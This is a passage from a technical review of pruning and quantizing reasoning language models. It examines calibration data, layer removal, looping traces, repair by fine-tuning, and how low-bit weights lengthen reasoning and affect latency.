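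The main evidence against RAC comes from Nguyen and colleagues' repeat tests. With Wanda at 40% sparsity, the 7B model scored 63.4 on MATH-500 when calibrated on its own traces and 70.2 when calibrated on web text. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, it scored 74.4, far below the 90.0 originally reported for RAC. Xiang and colleagues got 89.0 in nearly the same setting, so the low score is probably due to Nguyen and colleagues' setup. Overall, the results support calibrating reconstruction methods on the model's own traces. The benefit is large compared with web text or bare prompts, and smaller compared with worked solutions, especially on easy problems.

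### Calibrating on mathematics and testing on something else

A model pruned to preserve mathematics might lose other abilities. Xiang and colleagues found a hint of this in their SparseGPT tests when they calibrated on human-written mathematics solutions. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the 7B Qwen model scored 24.4 with these solutions and 26.6 with web text, and the 8B Llama model scored 9.5 and 14.1. Calibrating on the models' own mathematics traces gave higher scores than web text. With the selected traces, the Qwen model scored 38.8, only two points below the unpruned model.

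The Llama model's score on the same questions fell from 42.4 before pruning to 18.2, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its GSM8K score fell only from 91.6 to 84.8. Mathematics traces were still better calibration data for it than web text. Neither model was pruned using science traces, which would be the fairest comparison.

The scoring rule may affect how narrowly a pruned model specialises. Lim and colleagues calibrated RESP and the Wanda-related method FLAP on the same AIME traces and used them to remove the equivalent of seven layers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

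| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 72.2 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
| RESP | 62.2 | 33.5 | 50.6 |
| FLAP | 22.2 | 41.4 | 68.9 |
| LayerTrim | 60.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

RESP kept most of the model's mathematics score but lost half its science score, while FLAP did much better on science and code than on mathematics. Gradients of the loss on mathematics traces should favour units that matter for mathematics. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-14B, where RESP beat FLAP on every test.

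Calibrating on reasoning traces may harm instruction following more than science or code. Jiang and colleagues calibrated on traces from mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks, leaving out the prompts. They then retrained each pruned model and compared it with one calibrated on prompts. Across two models and four pruning methods, trace calibration gave higher code scores in seven of the eight comparisons and higher science scores in five, but lower scores in all eight on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, by up to 3.8 points. This may be because trace calibration preserves how well the model processes its own text at the expense of how well it processes the prompt, and there were also hints of this in Lucas and colleagues' measurements. But before the retraining, some IFBench scores were higher with trace calibration, so the pruning may not be the only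 cause.

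## Removing whole layers: longer thinking stops helping

Layer pruning, the removal of whole transformer layers, hurt ordinary language models less on multiple-choice questions than on tasks that required writing. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed 10 of the 40 layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. When they removed 27% of the 7-billion-parameter version, its score on a summarization test fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

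In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (October 2025, revised 2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues tried the same on reasoning models and found that removing one or two layers could ruin AIME scores while barely changing MMLU scores. They are not the group that developed RESP. They tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, which has 28. The second is an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on only 1,000 reasoning traces.

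### Three ways to choose a layer

Each transformer layer takes in a vector *h* for every token and adds an update to it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + f_i(h_i).$$

If an engineer deletes layer *i*, the next layer receives *h* without that update. ShortGPT deletes the layers whose updates change the direction of *h* least. It runs sample text through the model and gives each layer a block influence score,

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_i \cdot h_{i+1}}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_{i+1} \rVert}\right],$$

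where the fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and the average runs over tokens. A layer that turns (10, 0) into (10, 1) has a score of about 0.005, so it would be an early candidate for removal. (An appendix by Wang and colleagues words the rule the wrong way round, but ShortGPT removes the layers with low scores.) The weakness of the score is that it measures the size of a change, and a small change may still decide which digit the model writes next.

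The second method removes the deepest layers first but keeps the final one, because removing that causes a sharp drop. The third, LaCo, merges neighbouring layers. It replaces the weights θ of layer *l* and the *m* layers after it with

$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \sum_{k=1}^{m} (\theta_{l+k} - \theta_l).$$

When *m* is 1, the right-hand side reduces to θ of layer *l* + 1, so merging two layers by this formula is the same as deleting the earlier one. In the versions with one or two layers removed, LaCo merged separate pairs, so any advantage it had there probably came from its choice of layers, not from merging.

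ShortGPT and LaCo chose quite different layers to remove. ShortGPT, calibrated on books, removed layers 20, 17 and 21 from Qwen3-8B and layers 16 and 17 from s1.1-7B, all near the middle. LaCo chose layers closer to the end, removing 34, 29 and 33 from Qwen3-8B and 22 and 18 from s1.1-7B.

### More thinking and more attempts

Wang and colleagues measured test-time scaling in two ways. The first was accuracy with thinking budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, averaged over three runs. They tested the models on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and another language model, GLM-4.5-Flash, judged the answers.

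Removing one layer from s1.1-7B weakened the benefit of longer thinking, regardless of the method used to choose the layer. With two layers removed, its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond stayed flat or fell as the thinking budget grew, and its AIME score was close to zero. Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain from longer thinking after one layer was removed, but Wang and colleagues report that it lost the gain after two or three were removed.

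Their tests of sampling settings include exact AIME scores for the pruned Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer removed | 35.2 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Two layers removed | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

Removing a second layer cut the model's remaining accuracy by two-thirds at the largest budget. But longer thinking still nearly doubled its score, from 7.8 to 14.8, and scores rose by 9 and 10 points in two smaller repeats of the same setting. For this model, "collapse" describes the level of accuracy better than the response to extra thinking.

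The scores at 512 tokens are surprisingly high. DeepSeek-R1 averages almost 9,000 thinking tokens on contest problems, so a damaged 8B model is unlikely to solve a third of AIME in 512. The model probably kept reasoning in its answer after the evaluators cut off its thinking. If so, the budget limited only part of its reasoning. The largest budget is also modest, since the distilled 7B Qwen model averages more than 12,000 tokens on the same contest. The experiment doesn't show whether a lightly pruned model could recover its lost accuracy with 20,000 or 30,000 tokens.

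The second measurement, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right, for *k* up to 32. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@32 of 81%, so pass@32 can stay high after single attempts have become nearly useless. Users benefit only if they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

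In the first version of the experiment, with *k* up to 16, ShortGPT and deepest-first pruning both badly reduced s1.1-7B's pass@k on AIME, but LaCo did not. With two layers removed, the LaCo model sometimes beat the uncompressed one, though on 30 problems this may well be luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging is a promising way to preserve the benefit of repeated sampling. That is doubtful given the algebra above, and a fairer test would compare merging with deleting the layers that LaCo picked.

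### Traces that go round in circles

Wang and colleagues also measured how often traces get stuck in loops. Their loop fraction is the share of traces in which some 30-word sequence occurs at least ten times. The idea comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which required 20 repetitions, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

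When ShortGPT removed one layer from Qwen3-8B, the fraction of traces containing a loop rose from 0.1 to 0.4. When it removed two, every trace contained a loop. LaCo caused far fewer loops in the same model, so looping depends on which layers are removed.

However, fewer loops didn't mean more right answers. After very light fine-tuning, the LaCo version of Qwen3-8B with one layer removed solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, while the ShortGPT version solved 13. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in ordinary models when they removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Mistral model. Removing any one of several layers from the Qwen and Llama models sharply lowered their mathematics and code scores, but the text remained fluent and no more repetitive than usual. Removing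 layer 24 from the Mistral model made its output much more repetitive, but its scores held because it gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

Some of the loss in those models came from basic arithmetic errors. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. To separate calculation from long reasoning, Shrestha and colleagues asked for answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token. Removing layers near the middle of the Llama model lowered its accuracy even on this test, which had no chain of thought in which errors could build up.

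Wang and colleagues illustrate looping with traces from s1.1-7B after one layer was removed. In one trace, the task is to count the integers *k* from −500 to 500 for which log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) has exactly one real solution. The model finds *k* = 8, writes "But wait, let me check again", and keeps returning to the case where *k* is negative and dismissing it. The researchers describe this as repetitive self-doubt about invalid cases.

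The negative cases are in fact valid. For *k* = −1, the equation becomes *x*² + 5*x* + 4 = 0. Its roots are −1 and −4, and both logarithms are defined only at −1. Every other negative *k* also gives exactly one solution, so the right answer is 501, and 500 of those values are negative. The model kept checking the part that contained its mistake but missed it because each check repeated the same faulty reasoning. The quantized 32B model missed its copying error in the angle problem the same way.

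A second trace shows a cruder failure. The problem asks for the smallest *m* for which *m*⁴ + 1 is divisible by the square of a certain prime. The model correctly identifies the prime as 17, then repeats the true but unhelpful statement that 17 divides 83521 − 17 until it runs out of tokens.

Pipis and colleagues developed an explanation for unpruned models that also fits both traces. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the correct new step has probability 0.7 in the training data, and going back to restate something has probability 0.3. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four plausible alternatives splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each of the five steps 0.14. Going back is then the most likely single action. After the model has repeated itself a few times, the repetition in its context makes further repetition even more likely. Removing a layer could start this process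 by making the correct step harder to identify. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by comparing the probabilities that a pruned and an uncompressed model give to the next useful step.

### Self-checks before and after fine-tuning

Loops full of "let me check" would inflate any count of self-checking, so Wang and colleagues filtered out unproductive repetition first. GPT-4o-mini then counted three behaviours in s1.1-7B's AIME traces: verification, backtracking and setting subgoals, which means splitting the problem into parts. They repeated the count after retraining all of each pruned model's weights on 1,000 reasoning traces. These are averages per trace:

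| Layers removed | Verification: pruned | Fine-tuned | Backtracking: pruned | Fine-tuned | Subgoals: pruned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | – | 2.07 | – | 4.97 | – |
| ShortGPT, one | 0.87 | 2.33 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 4.10 |
| ShortGPT, two | 0.47 | 2.03 | 0.53 | 2.33 | 1.23 | 3.40 |
| Deepest first, one | 0.43 | 1.97 | 1.73 | 1.97 | 4.20 | 3.83 |
| Deepest first, two | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 2.77 | 2.07 | 2.97 |
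| LaCo, one | 0.87 | 2.03 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 3.10 | 4.07 |
| LaCo, two | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 2.47 | 0.17 | 3.17 |

Verification fell by 60% when ShortGPT removed one layer and by 78% when it removed two, though Wang and colleagues call the decline modest. All the averages are multiples of 1/30, so each apparently comes from one trace per problem. If so, the one-layer drop from 2.17 checks per problem to 0.87 is a drop from 65 checks to 26 over the whole contest, which is too large to put down to chance.

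Part of the fall may come from the filtering. If evaluators discard half of a trace because it is a loop, the remaining text has less room for checks of any kind, and a count per thousand useful tokens might have dropped less. But a shortage of text alone wouldn't explain why the model, without its deepest layer, verified a fifth as often as before while backtracking almost as much.

After fine-tuning, verification and backtracking returned to about their original frequency. Verification ended between 1.97 and 2.70 per trace, compared with 2.17 originally, and backtracking between 1.83 and 2.77, compared with 2.07. Only subgoals stayed clearly lower. Wang and colleagues write that fine-tuning mostly fails to restore the behaviours. Counts did stay below the original in 12 of the 18 comparisons, but six of those are for subgoals, and verification fell short by at most 0.2 per trace. Accuracy,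 however, stayed lower, especially in the models that had lost two layers.

The likely reason is the training data. The repair used the same 1,000 traces that had turned an ordinary Qwen model into s1.1-7B. Training on them can restore a habit of style, such as writing "let me verify this", but they may be far too few to rebuild whatever the missing layer computed. A count of checks therefore can't show that self-verification works. Showing that requires an experiment that inserts or identifies errors and measures how often the model catches them.

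### Attempts at repair

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces raised the accuracy of models missing two layers by up to 20 points on MATH-500, but they remained well below the originals, and longer thinking still didn't help them as it should. Fine-tuning did little for models missing one layer and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because Qwen3-8B was already a better reasoner than the small dataset could make it. Wang and colleagues then retrained the pruned s1.1-7B models on 10,000 mathematical traces written by DeepSeek-R1. That worked much better, though models missing two layers still recovered only partially.

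They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These are the best scores it gave for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Layers removed | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT, one | 88.0 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| ShortGPT, two | – | 37.4 | 20.0 |
| Deepest first, one | 92.6 | 50.5 | 60.0 |
| Deepest first, two | 93.4 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| LaCo, one | 93.4 | 51.0 | 26.7 |
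| LaCo, two | 71.8 | 40.4 | 16.7 |

(The dash replaces a set of scores identical to those of s1.1-7B, probably a copying error.)

The deepest-first results are an exception to the general finding that fine-tuning fails. After losing its two deepest removable layers, the repaired model scored about as well as the one that had lost a single layer. Selection explains some of this result, because Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate for each test by the score on that same test. On AIME, the model missing two layers scored 36.7, 26.7, 56.7, 46.7 and 20.0 at the five learning rates, from lowest to highest, so its best score is partly luck. But on MATH-500, two neighbouring rates gave similar scores of 91.8 and 93.4, so light fine-tuning seems to have worked in this one case on problems of moderate difficulty.

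More extensive retraining has recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three ordinary models, far more than the two or three layers removed in the experiments above. They then retrained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions that the original models had written for GSM8K's training problems. Retraining raised the Qwen model's GSM8K score from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and the Llama model's from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%. When they removed only two layers, the models kept 85 to 90% of their performance and ran 10 to 15% faster, but none of the tests was as hard as AIME.

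Companies that prune layers for a product retrain on far more data. NVIDIA, in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), cut a reasoning model to 56 layers and then trained it to match the original's predictions on about 60 billion tokens. The 1,000 traces total 4.7 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of that. The failed repairs are good evidence that a small repair isn't enough after two layers are removed, but we can infer little from them about what full retraining could recover.

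Wang and colleagues also tried changing how the pruned model samples its tokens, because this takes no extra compute. The table gives Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 scores at the 8,192-token budget.

| Sampling setting | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 36.3 | 8.5 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 48.1 | 12.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| No repetition penalty | 47.8 | 14.4 |
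| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 46.7 | 11.1 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| No frequency penalty | 43.3 | 17.8 |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 15.6 | 4.4 |

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Moderate temperatures score up to 12 points higher than 0, but Pipis and colleagues found that uncompressed reasoning models also loop more at low temperatures, so this fix isn't specific to pruning. They regard temperature as a stopgap because randomness can get a model out of a loop but doesn't teach it the step it was missing.

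The penalties are meant to prevent repetition directly. A repetition penalty makes every token that has already appeared less likely, and a frequency penalty lowers a token's score further each time it appears. Both made matters worse, but they penalize all repetition, and mathematics has to reuse the same digits, variables and equals signs. At a frequency penalty of 0.1, a token that has occurred 100 times loses 10 from its raw score, which divides its odds by about 22,000. After a page of working, the model can hardly write an equation. The result shows that these penalties are unsuitable for long traces, but not that a pruned model would still fail if something blocked only its loops.

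### Removing one layer at a time

Wang and colleagues tested whether any layers could be removed safely by deleting each layer of both models in turn and running the result on AIME 2024 at every thinking budget. Deleting just one layer hurt performance in most cases, often badly. They conclude that the ability to benefit from longer thinking is spread over nearly the whole network.

Results on easier tests are more uneven. Nepal and colleagues, and later Shrestha and colleagues, found a few layers whose removal sharply reduced mathematics performance, while removing others made little difference. The critical layers differed from model to model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers*, a 2025 study of layer removal, adds that the scoring method matters. Tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers mostly reveal damage from removing early layers, while tests that make the model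 write reveal damage from removing middle and deep ones.

The findings are compatible if solving a hard problem depends a little on every layer and an easy one can be solved without most of them. Noise could also make the damage look more widespread than it is, since the search covered 64 pruned models on only 30 problems. Repeating the search on the 120 problems that Liu and colleagues pooled would settle much of this. So would testing a third model, since s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B already differ in how well they withstand losing one layer.

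If nearly every layer matters, the layers differ little in importance and are hard to rank, and ShortGPT's ranking is indeed unstable. When calibrated on books, ShortGPT would first remove layers 20, 17 and 21 from Qwen3-8B, but when calibrated on MATH-500 or AIME problems, it would start with layers 2, 3 and 1. The order hardly changed for an ordinary Llama model.

Calibrating on mathematics may make the choice of layer worse. With MATH-500 as the sample text, ShortGPT would remove layer 2 of s1.1-7B first. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting layer 2 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base for s1.1-7B, sharply lowered its scores and filled its output with repetition. In contrast, a model's own mathematical traces were the best calibration data for pruning single weights. Block influence uses the data only to measure how much a layer changes a vector's direction, and even a small change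 can evidently be essential for mathematics.

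## How much longer quantized models reason, and what it costs

Storing a reasoning model's weights in 4 bits usually changes its accuracy little. But the model may need more tokens to reach the same answers, and each extra token offsets some of the time saved by the smaller weights. Accuracy scores don't measure this effect, which Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*.

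They quantized the weights of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They tried GPTQ, AWQ, plain rounding to the nearest grid point, HQQ (which needs no calibration data) and ParoQuant (which rotates pairs of channels to flatten outliers). Their six reasoning tests included BBH, a mixture of 23 kinds of multi-step puzzle, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each model answered 100 questions per test, or all 30 for AIME 2025, at temperature 0.

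### The inflation ratio

The CoT Token Inflation Ratio compares the average trace length $\bar\ell$ of the quantized model with that of the uncompressed one on the same questions:

$$\text{CTIR} = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{quantized}} - \bar\ell_{\text{uncompressed}}}{\bar\ell_{\text{uncompressed}}} \times 100\%.$$

On BBH, the uncompressed 4B model averaged 2,674 tokens and its 4-bit GPTQ version averaged 3,417, an inflation of 27.8%. The table shows the mean of the six inflation ratios for each version, next to its average accuracy on the same tests.

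| Version | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Inflation | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 72.5 | – | 74.8 | – |
| 4-bit plain rounding | 61.2 | +42.5% | 75.6 | +43.0% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | +8.2% | 74.1 | +14.4% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | +12.0% | 74.6 | +3.7% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 70.7 | +6.0% | 77.3 | +3.9% |
| 4-bit ParoQuant | 72.8 | +4.7% | – | – |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | +276.1% | 68.4 | +32.8% |
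| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | +48.7% | 74.7 | +19.0% |
| 3-bit HQQ | 55.4 | +292.1% | 64.4 | +60.1% |
| 3-bit ParoQuant | 66.4 | +24.5% | – | – |

(For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Lian and colleagues report accuracy but no lengths. Its uncompressed score of 44% on GSM8K's school problems suggests that the test software often failed to read its answers.)

The 30B model gives the clearest evidence that testing only accuracy can miss how much longer a quantized model reasons. With 3-bit GPTQ, it lost 0.1 points of accuracy and wrote 19% more. With plain 4-bit rounding, it lost no accuracy but wrote 43% more, and its traces on LiveCodeBench grew from 15,374 tokens to 28,088.

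The two largest figures in the table mean something else. The 4B model's +276% with 3-bit AWQ is the mean of these six ratios:

| AIME 2025 | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | BBH | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +45% | +34% | +78% | +184% | +358% | +957% |

Without MBPP the mean would be 140%. On MBPP the average trace grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 while accuracy fell from 92% to 41%, so the increase mostly reflects a model failing at the task rather than reasoning longer and still solving it. The mean is also a poor guide to the length of a typical trace. If the only limit was the model's context of about 256,000 tokens, the whole increase could come from 18 in 100 traces running until they hit that limit, with the other 82 as short as before.

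Averaging ratios also gives a test with short traces the same weight as one with long traces. Under plain 4-bit rounding, 409 extra tokens on GSM8K counted as +36%, while 2,871 extra tokens on AIME counted as +14%. The total number of tokens matters more for cost and waiting time. 3-bit AWQ increases the 4B model's total output by 223%.

### Why the earlier study saw almost nothing

Liu and colleagues had found in 2025 that mild quantization left trace length about the same. At 3 bits, traces were longer in both studies, most of all in the smallest model. At 4 bits, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The 40% figures come from plain rounding, which the earlier study did not use for its length comparison. With the better methods, the increase is 4 to 14%, which is easy to miss in a chart of average lengths.

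The two studies also used different models and decoding settings. The earlier study used the R1 distillations and QwQ-32B, and sampled at temperature 0.6. Lian and colleagues chose temperature 0 to remove randomness between runs, but both DeepSeek and Pipis and colleagues observed that reasoning models are more prone to repeat themselves at that temperature. If quantization makes a model slightly more prone to looping, the model might therefore loop at temperature 0 but not at 0.6. The earlier study also limited each response to 32,768 tokens, which kept runaway traces from dominating the averages. Nobody has yet run the same quantized models with both decoding settings to measure how much of the added length comes from the decoding.

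Temperature 0 doesn't remove noise from the comparison between two models, either. Rounding occasionally changes a token early in a trace, and the text after it then differs too and may be longer or shorter by chance. With 100 questions and one trace each, some of the measured increases and decreases in length will be due to chance alone. Under 4-bit AWQ, the 4B model's traces became 7% shorter on GPQA-Diamond and 36% longer on MBPP.

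Detecting a small effect on reasoning length can take a large test. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B and three quantized versions of it three times on each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, at temperature 0.6. For each problem, it compared each quantized model's average thinking length with the original's.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mean thinking tokens | Change | Accuracy |
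|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2,051 | – | 94.1% |
| Mixed precision, 5.70 bits on average | 2,051 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Mixed precision, 4.72 bits on average | 2,097 | +2.2% | 94.7% |
| Uniform 4-bit | 2,111 | +2.9% | 94.6% |

The same model's thinking on the same problem varies in length by about 19% from run to run, so nobody could notice a 3% change in a single conversation. Comparing the models problem by problem makes the change detectable. The differences between the uniform 4-bit model and the original have a standard deviation of about 610 tokens, which over 1,319 problems gives a standard error of 17 tokens, against an average difference of 59. If most of the spread is sampling noise, one run on 100 problems would have a standard error of about 100 tokens, or 5%. In the broader study, most 4-bit results on GSM8K lie between −3% and +6% and could not be distinguished from zero. The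 exceptions are plain rounding in both models and AWQ in the 30B model, at +15%.

The mixed-precision versions give each group of layers its own width, from 2 to 8 bits, according to how much rounding it disturbs the model's predictions. Helcig and colleagues measure the disturbance by the overlap between the original's probabilities *p* for the next token and the quantized model's *q*,

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k),$$

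averaged over many positions. If the original gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the quantized model gives them 60% and 40%, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The 5.70-bit version was built for an overlap of about 99%, and its thinking was no longer than the original's. The 4.72-bit version had only to keep its benchmark scores, which it did at the price of slightly longer traces. Rounding therefore doesn't lengthen traces at every precision. In this model and on easy problems, the effect begins somewhere between 4.7 and 5.7 bits.

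Good 4-bit quantization makes reasoning perhaps 3% longer on school-level mathematics. The increase is probably larger on contest problems and code, but the evidence for those comes from samples of 30 to 100 questions.

### From tokens to seconds

If quantization makes generating each token *s* times faster but lengthens the reasoning trace by a fraction *i*, the time for an answer changes by a factor of (1 + *i*) / *s*. The speedup disappears when *i* reaches *s* − 1.

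Lian and colleagues found a case where this happened. Their 4-bit Qwen3-4B generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU. At unchanged length, the BBH questions should have taken 204 to 238 seconds, down from 285 with the original model, but they took 292. The 27.8% increase in output length measured with GPTQ would explain this, since with a 1.25-fold speedup the expected time is 285 × 1.278 / 1.25 = 291 seconds.

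The speed-up was easy to lose because it was small. On the slower L40S, Helcig and colleagues measured 1.86 times the original throughput for their 4.72-bit Qwen3-8B on a reasoning workload. Generating 2.2% more tokens reduces the effective speed-up to about 1.82 times. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit Llama models answered single requests 1.5 to 2.5 times faster, and by the formula they would have to generate 50 to 150% more tokens to cancel that gain. Four-bit weights therefore still save time in most settings. The speed-up is at risk with small models on fast hardware, with crude rounding and with 3-bit weights.

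On a busy server, longer traces may slow requests disproportionately. Lian and colleagues ran the 30B model with 64 requests at a time and varied only how many tokens it could use for thinking. With 10% more thinking, throughput fell from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second, and the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word of the answer rose from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds. Long traces occupy the GPU for longer and fill its memory with cached keys and values, so other requests have to queue. However, the test compares one model with itself at different lengths, so it leaves out the faster generation and extra cache memory that a 4-bit model would provide.

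Agents that call tools think before each call, so the extra tokens could add up over a task. On a test of multi-turn tool use, with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens per step, the 4B model with 4-bit GPTQ used 13% more thinking tokens than the original (7,425 against 6,556) and made about as many tool calls (7.85 against 7.56). At 3 bits it used barely more tokens than at 4, but its success rate fell from 52% to 31%. The per-step limit may have kept its thinking from growing longer. The 30B model used 3% more thinking tokens than the original at 4 bits and 24% more at 3 bits.

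### More steps and more repetition

Lian and colleagues split MBPP traces into steps to see what the extra tokens contain, and compared the 3-bit GPTQ versions of both Qwen3 models with the originals on each problem. The quantized model took more steps on most problems. When they read the traces, they noticed more self-doubt ("wait", "let me verify"), more retries and more restating of earlier steps, with no gain in correct answers.

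They then tried to measure repetition by using an embedding model to turn each step into a vector. A step counted as repeated if its cosine similarity with any other step in the trace passed a threshold. Most traces scored higher on repetition after quantization. However, this score tends to rise with length even if the style of reasoning stays the same, because each step in a longer trace has more steps it could match. If any two steps have a 1% chance of matching, each step has a 17% chance of counting as repeated in a trace of 20 steps and a 32% chance in a trace of 40. Comparing stretches of equal length would be a fairer test. Without that comparison, the evidence that quantized models take more steps is stronger than the evidence that they repeat themselves at a higher rate.

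The researchers also argue that inflation isn't just a symptom of failure. In the 30B model, traces grew more on questions the uncompressed model had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong, where some quantized versions even wrote less. Part of this pattern would appear even if quantization had no effect. In the GSM8K test, wrong answers came with 2.4 times as many thinking tokens as right ones. Questions chosen because the original model failed on them will therefore include many on which its trace happened to run long, and almost any second attempt at those would be shorter. The opposite holds for questions chosen because it succeeded.

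For a cleaner comparison, Helcig and colleagues kept only the 1,192 problems that the original and the uniform 4-bit model both solved in all three runs. The 4-bit model still used 62 more thinking tokens, or 3.4%. So quantization does lengthen successful reasoning, though only slightly on this test.

### Cheap remedies

Asking for brevity works unevenly. These are results for Qwen3-4B with GPTQ on MBPP:

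| Added instruction | 4-bit: accuracy | Tokens | 3-bit: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,380 | 88 | 9,704 |
| Do not think | 90 | 4,496 | 83 | 7,494 |
| Use as few tokens as possible | 87 | 5,211 | 77 | 6,710 |
| Do not restate earlier steps | 81 | 3,767 | 80 | 7,367 |

At 4 bits, bluntly telling the model not to think cut its tokens by 16% without lowering accuracy, and made its traces shorter than the uncompressed model's 4,692 tokens. With 100 questions, a drop of three or even five points could be chance, but at 3 bits every instruction lowered accuracy by at least five points. Penalizing repeated tokens also shortened traces on AIME 2025 but often clearly reduced the number of correct answers, much as it did in models with layers removed.

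Better calibration data improved accuracy and reduced token use without changing how people use the model. With 3-bit GPTQ calibrated on Wikipedia text, the 4B model averaged 28% accuracy and about 30,000 tokens. Calibrating on the model's own mathematical traces raised average accuracy to 65% and cut the average length to about 12,000 tokens. Lian and colleagues used such traces for all their main results, so a 3-bit model calibrated on ordinary text could use many more tokens than the first table suggests.

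### Training at low precision

The repair that helped most was quantization-aware training, which lets the model adjust to its rounded weights. During training the model keeps a high-precision copy *W* of each weight but computes its output with the rounded version *Ŵ*. The difficulty is that rounding is a staircase. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient would never tell *W* which way to move. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, pretends in the backward pass that rounding did nothing:

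$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat W} \quad \text{as long as } W \text{ lies within the range of the grid.}$$

On a grid with steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.31 is rounded to 0.3. If the gradient keeps pushing the weight upward, the hidden copy rises to 0.33 and then 0.34 while the model still uses 0.3. Once the copy passes 0.35, the model uses 0.4. After training, engineers discard the copy and keep the rounded weights.

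Lian and colleagues applied DiscQuant, which tunes the rounding of all the weights together against the model's final output, to the 3-bit 4B model. The resulting model reached 68% accuracy with about 9,500 tokens per trace, compared with 65% and 12,000 for the best GPTQ version and 73% and 8,500 for the uncompressed model. In this one model, DiscQuant removed most of the extra length seen with GPTQ and recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. A plausible reason for the improvement is that GPTQ corrects each layer separately, whereas training on whole traces also penalizes errors that appear only in the model's predictions.

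Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of such training, *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* They started from GPTQ weights, trained on mathematical traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and finished with reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the five tests that Liu and colleagues used.

| Model | Uncompressed | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit, trained | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit, trained |
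|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.10 | 12.61 | 31.67 | 0.31 | 15.27 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.72 | 38.07 | 43.26 | 5.68 | 28.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.63 | 54.96 | 62.38 | 6.16 | 41.89 |

At 3 bits, training recovered about half of what the two larger models had lost. At 2 bits, the 4B model was useless before training. Afterwards it solved 78% of MATH-500 but no LiveCodeBench problems, and it did no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond. Lv and colleagues attribute the uneven results to training data that was mostly mathematics.

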